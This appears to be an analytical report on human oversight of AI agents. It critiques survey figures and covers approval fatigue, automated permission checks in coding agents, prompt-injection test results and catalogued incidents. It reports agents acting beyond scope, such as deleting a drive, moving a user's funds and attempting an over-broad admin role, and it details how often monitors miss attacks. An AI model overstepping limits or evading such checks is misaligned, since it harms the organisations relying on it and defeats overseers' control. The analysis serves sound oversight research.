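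These figures look like guesses. If there are 79 agents per person, only 30 other machine identities per person remain, compared with 82 of all kinds in the previous year's survey. Unless more than 50 of those 82 were already agents, the number of ordinary machine identities per person must have fallen sharply. Respondents also expected their human identities to grow by 56% within a year, an increase that hiring can hardly explain.

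Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of agents' authority, because a thousand certificates that each identify one web server may matter less than one agent with administrator permissions.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Most of the problems in this life cycle predate AI agents. Entro Security's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* reports that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old in 2025, and that over 2% of active secrets were more than ten years old. Veza (2025) found that 38% of all accounts in its data, human and non-human, were dormant. Arrakis's 76% is twice as high, but the two companies may define dormancy differently, so it isn't clear that agents are worse.

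The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) concludes that AI magnifies existing weaknesses in ownership, visibility and credentials rather than creating a new kind of identity problem. That seems right for abandoned accounts and old keys, since a company that can't retire a backup script will probably fail to retire an agent for the same reasons.

Agents differ most from other automated accounts when their access is reviewed. Sophos points out that a backup account does the same job every night. A reviewer can therefore remove any permission that job doesn't use. OpenAI notes that agents are less predictable. A permission missing from three months of an agent's logs may be one it will need next week or one it should never have had. Only someone who knows what the agent is for can tell which, so a missing owner is a bigger problem when reviewing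 an agent than when reviewing a backup script.

Sophos also warns that agents can start other agents, each with new credentials, without a person being involved. It gives no figure for how often this happens. A company that names an owner only when an employee creates an agent will have no owner for any agents created this way.

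## How much do agents do without a person checking?

An agent with a named owner and narrow permissions can still act all day without anyone checking its work. The online shop's manager could approve each refund, watch the agent work, or read the log on Friday. Surveys mostly show which of these checks a company uses somewhere in its business. Usage data from agent developers shows how often people carry them out, though so far mainly in programming.

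### What companies say they allow

In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, Zorz reports. A company would count towards the 70% whether it had dropped approval only for password resets or for every change to its servers, so the figure doesn't measure how much companies have loosened their rules.

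Lagonsin reports that 29% of respondents were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with it granting or revoking access permissions. The second figure is more worrying, because an agent that can grant permissions can give itself or another agent more access.

The survey's evidence on what respondents do, rather than what they are comfortable with, comes from the 56% who were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Of that group, 47% permitted autonomous AI actions in production, which is 26% of all respondents (0.56 × 0.47). The total would be higher if any of the other 44% also permitted them.

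In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 readers and panel members (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let certain low-risk changes go live based on automated tests alone. Another 24% were building towards this, and 42% expected to keep human review.

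In July, 75% had allowed such changes or were building towards them, compared with 56% in August. Companies are unlikely to have changed their practice that much in a month. The two surveys questioned separate, self-selected groups, and only about 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents, so random error alone could move the August figure by 9 points either way. A large part of both totals also consists of plans, which can change quickly. But respondents did have reasons for caution. Among those whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

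More companies keep a person involved when the stakes are high. Baron asked which controls organisations apply to agents' high-impact or sensitive actions:

| Control | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Policy-based restrictions | 59% |
| Human approval or review | 53% |
| Logging and monitoring afterwards only | 39% |
| Checks by software as the action runs | 32% |

The "only" in the third row is hard to take literally. If 39% of organisations had nothing except logs, every organisation with approval steps or policy restrictions would be in the other 61%, and at least 51% of all organisations would need to have both (53 + 59 − 61 = 51). More likely, some respondents meant that *some* of their agents' high-impact actions get only a log entry, in which case an organisation could be in both the 53% and the 39%.

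The SANS survey found that no single safeguard was in use at more than 40% of organisations, and ITPro puts the share using human approval at nearly four in ten. This may be consistent with Baron's 53%, because only 74% of the SANS organisations had AI systems that need credentials. If the 40% is a share of all organisations, it could be as much as 54% of those with such systems (40 ÷ 74).

Security teams seem more cautious with their own tools. Darktrace found that 70% let AI act in security operations only with a person's approval, while 14% let it act independently. In Illumio's survey, 32% were comfortable with AI running security investigations without review. These results are compatible because investigating mostly means reading data, while Darktrace asked about AI that also fixes problems.

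### Human involvement in a million tool calls

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 73% of its customers' tool calls had a human in the loop. It based this estimate on Claude's reading of each call and the instructions and conversation that led up to it.

The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes counted people who weren't supervising anything. For example, an agent that moderates comments processes text written by people who may not know the agent exists. When Claude found no person involved, it was nearly always right. So at least 27% of calls probably ran without a person involved, apart from any that a customer's own software held for approval.

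Agents with an apparent safeguard made 80% of the calls. That share includes calls from agents whose only safeguard was restricted permissions, which work without anyone watching. Agents with no visible safeguard made the other 20%, about 200,000 calls.

Human involvement falls as tasks get harder. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

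### How many actions can't be undone?

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an agent can make many calls in one task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^50). In practice they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers by email, and an agent that edits code may go weeks without making one.

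The published percentages also don't show whether people were checking the irreversible calls. Anywhere from none to all of the 0.8% could fall within the 27% without a person.

Anthropic had Claude score agents' tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, and trading cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high on both, which is reassuring if the scores are right. But Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A group with a low average risk can also contain a few dangerous calls.

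A reversible action can still do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. The shop could restore a deleted customer record from last week's backup, but only if it notices the deletion before the backup expires.

### How people supervise a coding agent

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

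Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to newcomers approving each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

However, the figures may reflect differences between heavy and light users rather than changes in people's habits. The sample covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been willing to give it more freedom from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

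Most turns are too short for supervision to matter much, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who steps away during such a long turn cannot interrupt it.

### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step is only useful if people sometimes say no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%.

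These rates could reflect careful review, since a careful reviewer should approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests they don't approve everything automatically. But they may have rejected plans only because they preferred a different design, and they may read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands, because plans are much more interesting.

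Many users had also reduced the number of permission prompts. In the August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing everything.

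To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs. The published totals give this table:

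| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

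Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%.

Real developers might do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own. They might also do worse, because they aren't expecting an evaluation and may see far more prompts. The experiment measured only missed dangers, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Judging the 89% therefore also requires the rate of false alarms. The closest figure in the announcement comes from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably justified.

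### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database.

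Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. With the automated check, the share was 2.4%.

Both figures are rates among flagged sessions only, so the comparison could reverse across all sessions if the safety system flagged the two kinds at different rates. Suppose the system flagged 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 4,000 of a million automated ones. Then 63 manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 96 automated ones (2.4% of 4,000) would contain serious harm. The automated check would have let through more harm overall, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

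Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If people kept manual approval for jobs that touch live systems, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of check worked equally well. In the tester experiment, both reviewers saw the same commands, so it is stronger evidence that the automated check catches more. The flagged sessions show only that this result is plausible in real use.

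### Automated checks as the default

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans would start in "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most requests for approval. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one internal case, the check stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control after an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data.

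Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer this result. Agents that stop less often can take on longer jobs, and it says auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That comparison isn't randomised either, and keen users may have adopted auto mode first.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same kinds of plan. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it was the default on every Claude Code plan by late November. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Administrators can turn it off, and in August Anthropic recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

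The February figures on auto-approval are therefore out of date. They describe a product that asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise, but new users now get auto-approval by default.

Cursor, an AI coding tool, has made a similar change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes an automated reviewer that is now the default for new Cursor users. It checks only a small share of actions, because Cursor's allowlists and sandboxes already cover many of them. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and interrupts around 7% of chats at least once. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions it misses.

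OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer too. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, each model faced 720 attempts to hijack it through planted instructions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's reviewer on, compared with 19.03% with full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, and the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

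Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic's check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately harsh, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. The test does confirm that the check can fail, and in auto mode often no person reviews what it lets through.

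### Rules that users write in advance

Users could decide in advance what an agent may do, instead of approving each action or leaving approval to a model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

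One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
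|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

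The difference between the rules group and the first group is statistically significant, but the difference between the rules group and the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, though the result was similar without them. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

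Anthropic's automated check can block actions itself, but the model in Yan's study could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, so the second group's result can't be compared with the check's. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required. With only 18 actions and one fixed decision on each, this only hints that the model's decisions were better than the participants'.

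Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of bad actions, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that human approval can work better under some conditions. Yan's participants saw 18 requests, each describing in ordinary language what would happen and to whom. Anthropic's testers saw shell commands, sometimes after dozens of others. A shop manager who gets five requests a day to approve large refunds is in a situation closer to that of Yan's participants.

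### Finding and stopping a bad action

If nobody approves an agent's actions beforehand, the company needs to be able to notice bad ones quickly and reconstruct what happened. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility and 49% claimed full auditing, so at least 35% claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Such a company might see that the support agent connected to the payment system, but not which refunds it issued.

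According to SecurityInfoWatch, 46% of the firms EMA surveyed could not "easily and completely" produce a 30-day record of an agent's actions. Some of them could presumably produce one with effort. That may be good enough for an investigation, but it is too slow for detecting an agent's actions as they happen.

EMA also asked how quickly firms could detect and contain an out-of-scope action. SecureWorld gives the answers:

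| How the firm would respond | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Within minutes, by automated means | 32% |
| Within hours, with manual steps | 55% |
| Only at a scheduled review | 8% |
| Only after measurable impact | 4% |

These delays matter more the faster the agent works. Suppose the shop's agent starts issuing a wrong $50 refund every minute. The shop loses $250 if the agent is stopped after five minutes, and $18,000 if it is stopped after six hours. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix, in which detection and response averaged 15 hours. A delay that long would cost the shop $45,000.

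The firms assessed their own abilities, and probably few have tested them on a real runaway agent. The 32% is more likely to be too high than too low, because respondents may assume that an alarm they have bought will work.

Software can also check whether an action is allowed when the agent attempts it. Only 34.2% of the firms in EMA's survey do this, according to Mascellino, close to the 32% in Baron's survey with runtime checks on high-impact actions. The others rely on permissions set earlier. When Baron asked what would most help respondents use more agents safely, the most common answer, given by 52%, was real-time visibility into agents' actions.

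### Is oversight eroding or changing form?

These findings could mean that people are giving up control. They approve almost every prompt, a quarter of coding sessions started with checks off before auto mode became the default, and most companies let AI do things that needed approval a year ago. When people are less involved in each step, an agent can do more before anyone objects.

Anthropic argues instead that oversight is moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when it matters. It therefore advises against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The tester experiment supports this advice. If people catch only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, removing most approval prompts loses much less protection than one would expect from the number removed.

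The evidence that monitoring has taken over is weaker. Anthropic relies mainly on the higher interruption rate among experienced users, but the common reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were clearly paying attention to the quality of the work, but that doesn't show they would notice a dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones.

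Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they had stopped watching closely.

Agents are also unusually easy to supervise from a distance when they write code. A developer can run tests on the finished code and reject it before it reaches a customer. The shop can't test a refund before sending it, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A company in these fields that stops requiring approval needs good monitoring instead, but only about a third of the firms EMA surveyed said they could stop a bad action within minutes. "Eroding" therefore seems the more accurate description so far for most companies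 outside software development.

Auto mode doesn't quite fit either reading, because another AI model does the checking and no person has to watch. This may reduce harm even as the agent is allowed to do more unsupervised. How much that matters depends partly on how well people monitor agents. Anthropic's experiment measured how often testers refused a dangerous command when prompted for approval, but not how often someone watching an agent in auto mode would stop a dangerous command that the AI check had let through.

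## How many organisations report agents acting outside their limits?

Whoever checks an agent's actions, some of them will go beyond what the company intended. In the main surveys on this, between 47% and 80% of organisations report some kind of trouble, and one survey of security chiefs gives 95%. The surveys asked about quite different events:

| Survey | Event reported | Period | Respondents | Share |
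|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Agents performed actions beyond their intended scope | No limit | 353, but probably only those with agents answered | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | None given | 445 | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Security incident involving an AI agent | Past 12 months | 445 | 47% |
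| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow | Past 12 months | 418 | 65% |
| EMA | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | None given | 202 | 65% |
| Illumio | AI-related security issue or warning sign | Past year | 1,100 | 76% |
| Trellix | Insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system | Past 12 months | 600 | 95% |

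An agent can exceed its limits without causing a security incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails a supplier to ask for a quote. Few security teams would investigate this. An incident can also involve an agent that did nothing wrong. If a thief copies the API key of the online shop's support agent and uses it to download customer records, the shop has had an incident involving an agent, even if the agent wasn't running.

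The results also depend on the period a survey covers. A company whose agent opened the wrong folder two years ago counts towards SailPoint's 80%, but wouldn't count in a survey about the past 12 months.

### What SailPoint's 80% includes

SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) prints its questions in full. One asked what types of action a company's agents had performed "beyond its intended scope", and respondents could tick several answers:

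| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
| Allowed inappropriate data to be downloaded | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Utilized the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
| Ordered something | 16% |
| Other | 4% |
| Never performed an unintended action | 20% |

SailPoint got the 80% by subtracting the last row from 100%. Some of those respondents may have ticked only "Utilized the internet", which could mean an agent looked something up when it should have relied on the company's files. At most 26% ticked only that option, so at least 54% reported some other kind of unintended action.

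The wording may have raised the total. The question is phrased as if agents had gone beyond their scope, and the option to deny this is last in the list. Several other questions in the survey had an "I don't know" option, but the published answers to this one don't include it.

The 80% is probably a share of companies with agents, although SailPoint describes it as a share of companies. Of all respondents, 13% said their company didn't use agents and 5% didn't know. If those people had also answered the question, most would presumably have ticked "never", which would account for nearly all of the remaining 20%. Almost every company with agents would then have had an unintended action. SailPoint more likely asked only the 82% whose companies used agents, in which case the 80% is about 66% of all respondents (0.80 × 0.82).

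SailPoint (2025) announced that 23% of respondents reported agents being "tricked into revealing access credentials", but the questionnaire option they ticked says only that an agent revealed them. An agent that printed an API key in a log file would count, even if nobody had tricked it. The 16% figure for orders is also hard to interpret, because the option gives both supply-chain orders and getting phished as examples. It could cover an agent that bought too many office supplies as well as one that paid a fraudster.

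### Who decides what the limits are?

In the survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations said that agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said never, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The remaining 39% gave some other answer, which might be "rarely", "often" or "don't know", so the share that has ever seen an agent exceed its permissions could be anywhere from 53% to 92%. The survey's press release says that 53% "have had" agents do so, which sounds like the total that has ever seen it happen.

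Respondents also have to know an agent's limits before they can say whether it exceeded them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 66% of respondents in the survey for Token Security said they had clear guardrails defining agents' boundaries. The other third presumably had to judge in hindsight, so they may have counted any action that someone disliked as exceeding limits.

Companies with strict limits may also look worse than companies with loose ones. If the shop caps its agent's refunds at $50 and the agent tries to issue one for $60, the shop has an out-of-scope action to report. The same refund would be within limits, and would not be reported, if the agent ran on the senior employee's login with no cap.

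It isn't always clear whether a failed attempt counts as acting outside limits. If an agent tries to issue a $60 refund that it isn't allowed to make and the refund is blocked, a careful respondent might still report it. In the Token Security survey, 11% of organisations automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope, 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry.

### From warning signs to financial losses

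Illumio's 76% includes the mildest events. The most common one, at 35%, was that AI had made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if someone had followed it, according to Lagonsin. This is bad advice and not an action, and a chatbot could have given it. Fewer respondents reported each of the events that resemble an agent exceeding its limits:

- 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval.
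- 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached.
- 24% said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

The same respondents could report all three, so the share reporting at least one could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. The 76% is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies have had an agent act out of scope. Employees, rather than agents, may also have made the unapproved connections, for example by linking a meeting assistant to the company calendar without asking the security team.

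EMA's survey found that 29.2% of firms had an out-of-scope agent action with measurable impact and 35.6% had a near miss, which someone caught before it did material damage. Both figures are shares of all 202 respondents, as TechInformed reports, but SecureWorld and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* give the 29% as a share of the firms that had an out-of-scope action.

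The arithmetic supports TechInformed. The two percentages add up to 64.8%, which rounds to the headline 65%, and they match whole numbers of firms, 59 and 72 out of 202. No whole number of the 131 affected firms gives 29.2%, since 38 firms would be 29.0% and 39 would be 29.8%. The mistake makes agents look safer than the survey found. It implies that 19% of firms suffered measurable impact, when the correct share is 29%, or 45% of the firms that had an out-of-scope action.

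Even the 29% covers a wide range of harm. The survey answer gave data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples, and EMA doesn't break the total down by type or severity. The 29% could include both a firm that spent an afternoon restoring files and one that lost its customer database. Mascellino reports that seven firms said they most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. In those cases, the effects had evidently spread beyond the company.

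EMA's figures may also understate the problem, because its sample included firms that were only evaluating agents. About 83% of firms ran at least six agents. If the rest ran none, 78% of firms with agents would have had an out-of-scope action (65 ÷ 83), and 35% of firms with agents would have had measurable impact.

### How many organisations suffered each kind of harm?

The survey for Token Security lists more specific consequences, but its percentages are easy to misread. In the post announcing them, Simko first presents them as shares of the organisations that had an incident, then writes that "six in ten" enterprises are experiencing data exposure and one in three is reporting financial losses, as if they were shares of all enterprises.

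Only the organisations with an incident can be the base. The survey found that no respondent reported zero material impact, which makes no sense for the 35% who had no incident. Multiplying each figure by 65% gives the share of all respondents:

| Consequence | Organisations with an incident | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure or mishandling of sensitive data | 61% | 40% |
| Disruption to operations | 43% | 28% |
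| Incorrect or unintended actions in business processes | 41% | 27% |
| Direct or indirect financial costs | 35% | 23% |
| Delays to services | 31% | 20% |

About four in ten organisations reported data exposure, and fewer than one in four reported a financial cost. Calling that cost a "loss" may be too strong, since it could be indirect, such as staff time spent on the investigation.

These figures are still high compared with EMA's. In the Token Security survey, 40% of respondents reported exposure or mishandling of data alone, while 29% of firms in EMA's survey reported harm of any kind. The Token Security list covers less serious events. "Mishandling" could include an agent copying a customer list into the wrong internal folder, where someone deleted it an hour later, and EMA's respondents could have called that a near miss. "Incorrect or unintended actions" is hardly a consequence, because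 it mostly restates that an agent did something wrong.

All of the roughly 270 organisations with an incident reported material impact, which is also suspicious because more than half of the affected firms in EMA's survey reported none. Perhaps respondents only remembered or reported an incident if it had done damage. EMA's 29% is probably the better estimate of the share of organisations that agents have harmed, though its margin of error is about 6 points.

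### Are agents or employees the bigger problem?

Trellix's 95% is the highest figure, but the same survey suggests that people still cause most insider incidents. Pogorelec reports that 587 of the 600 companies had at least one insider incident in the past year. On average, careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users made up 43% of a company's incidents, deliberate abuse by such users 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%.

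A 28% share of incidents can produce a figure like 95%. If each incident independently has a 28% chance of coming from an autonomous system, a company with nine incidents a year has a 95% chance of at least one such case (1 − 0.72⁹). All the companies had more than 1,000 employees, and nine insider incidents a year doesn't seem implausible at that size, particularly if the count includes emails to the wrong person.

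More than a quarter of incidents is still a lot for a technology many companies adopted only recently. But "autonomous systems" covers more than AI agents, and the survey doesn't compare how serious the incidents were. Security chiefs may also have been quicker to link an incident to AI because 78% of them already included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk.

### Is the problem getting worse?

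The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys seem to show a rapid increase. In September and November 2025, 47% of organisations reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, and by January 2026, 65% did. Chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point difference between random samples of this size.

However, the two 12-month periods overlap by at least eight months. For the rate to rise from 47% to 65%, at least a third of the organisations without an incident (18 ÷ 53) would have needed to have one in the two to four months between the surveys, which is possible but unlikely. The surveys also had different respondents and used different definitions. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes an incident involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", a broader category than the Zenity survey's.

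Comparing SailPoint's survey with EMA's does not give good evidence that agents are improving. The share of organisations reporting actions outside an agent's intended scope was 80% in SailPoint's 2025 survey and 65% in EMA's 2026 survey. However, SailPoint's list of such actions included using the internet, its percentage was probably based only on companies with agents, and EMA surveyed a different mix of firms. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask similar organisations the same question each year and record how many agents they run.

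### How often does each agent go out of scope?

SecureWorld reports that more than 43% of the firms EMA surveyed had between six and 20 distinct active agents, and nearly 40% had more than 20. These counts allow a rough estimate of the chance that any one agent had acted out of scope at least once. If every firm had six agents and the agents failed independently, EMA's 65% would imply a chance of 16%. With 20 agents per firm, it would be 5%, and with 100 it would be 1%.

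The question didn't specify a time period, so these figures aren't yearly rates, though most of the firms had run agents in production for less than two years. The figures also count firms rather than actions, so a firm whose agent opened one wrong file counts the same as a firm whose agents do so every day.

### Who or what caused it?

Suppose the shop finds that its agent issued a $400 refund when it was only supposed to refund up to $50. The model may have misread a ticket and chosen the wrong amount, an administrator may have forgotten to set the limit in the payment system, or a customer may have hidden instructions in the ticket. The shop could truthfully report an out-of-scope action in all three cases. More than one cause may also apply, since a limit in the payment system would have stopped both the model's mistake and the customer's attack.

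The headline figures combine violations that have different causes and need different remedies. The Cloud Security Alliance's article on scope control attributes violations to excessive permissions, ambiguous instructions, unapproved intermediate steps and gradual drift from the original goal. It doesn't report how common each cause is. Zenity (2026) gives the example of a support agent that is supposed to retrieve information but starts modifying records. The model went beyond its task, but someone had also given it permission to make those changes.

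Press coverage sometimes blames agents anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes the Token Security survey, which counted incidents *involving* an agent or workflow. As with the stolen API key, an agent may have been involved in some of those incidents without causing them.

Many companies could not tell a survey what caused an incident. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) covers a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners, nearly all of whom use agents in software development. Two in five organisations said they could not reconstruct what an agent had done, rising to 46% in financial services. At 53% of organisations, logs record agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token.

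Attacks are especially easy to miss. Only 30% of organisations in that survey said they could detect prompt injection. If an attacker hijacks an agent at one of the others, that organisation may well report that its agent misbehaved, not that it was attacked.

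## What happened in the documented cases?

Surveys rarely separate a model's mistake from a missing limit or an attack, so finding the cause means examining individual incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) covers 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It comes from the data-security company Cyera, which also worked on Oso's study of unused permissions. Halamish and Tokarev count 344 of the incidents as verified cases of agents causing damage relevant to businesses. In 188 cases, they report, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

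The records came from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), safety research, the security press and online discussions of system failures. The team used Claude Opus 4.7, with a series of prompts, to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and group them. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand and adjusted them.

The manual review matters a great deal because under 5% of the records made it into the final set. If the model had wrongly kept 2% of the other 6,902 records, the reviewers would have had to find 138 false cases among fewer than 500 records. Halamish and Tokarev don't give the model's error rate or explain what a case needed to count as verified.

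### What the catalogue counts

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails and extended privileges | 59 |
| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| *of which* deletion and code destruction | 65 |
| *of which* service and physical disruption | 30 |
| *of which* silent corruption of data or code | 23 |
| *of which* financial harm | 19 |

The three main categories add up to 218 cases. That is 126 fewer than the 344 verified cases and 30 more than the 188 cases of direct harm without an attacker, so it is unclear which group they are meant to cover. The text also gives two sizes, 22 and 18, for what seems to be the same data category.

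Deletions are the largest group, at 30% of the 218, but they are also easy to notice. A company may never notice that an agent copied a password into a log, and a company that does notice has little reason to publicise it. Halamish and Tokarev think data exposure and access-control failures are heavily underreported.

Many of the examples are GitHub posts in which a single user reports a fault in Claude Code. One user asked the agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a token meant to track the dollar, between two of the user's own wallets. Another user left the agent alone for 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted much of a Windows drive. These reports may well be accurate, but each depends on one person's account, and "enterprise incident" is a loose description of damage to someone's own computer.

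Other examples may not involve an agent's action. Halamish and Tokarev include the exposure of 3.7 million customer records linked to a Sears chatbot, but they also describe a publicly accessible database or interface. Outsiders could have read an open database regardless of what the chatbot did. They attribute a leak of Claude Code's source code to an agent working too fast, whereas their colleague Tal Eisner calls it a minor developer mistake. The catalogue also lists three separate bills of exactly $47,000 from agents stuck in loops, which may be versions of the same story.

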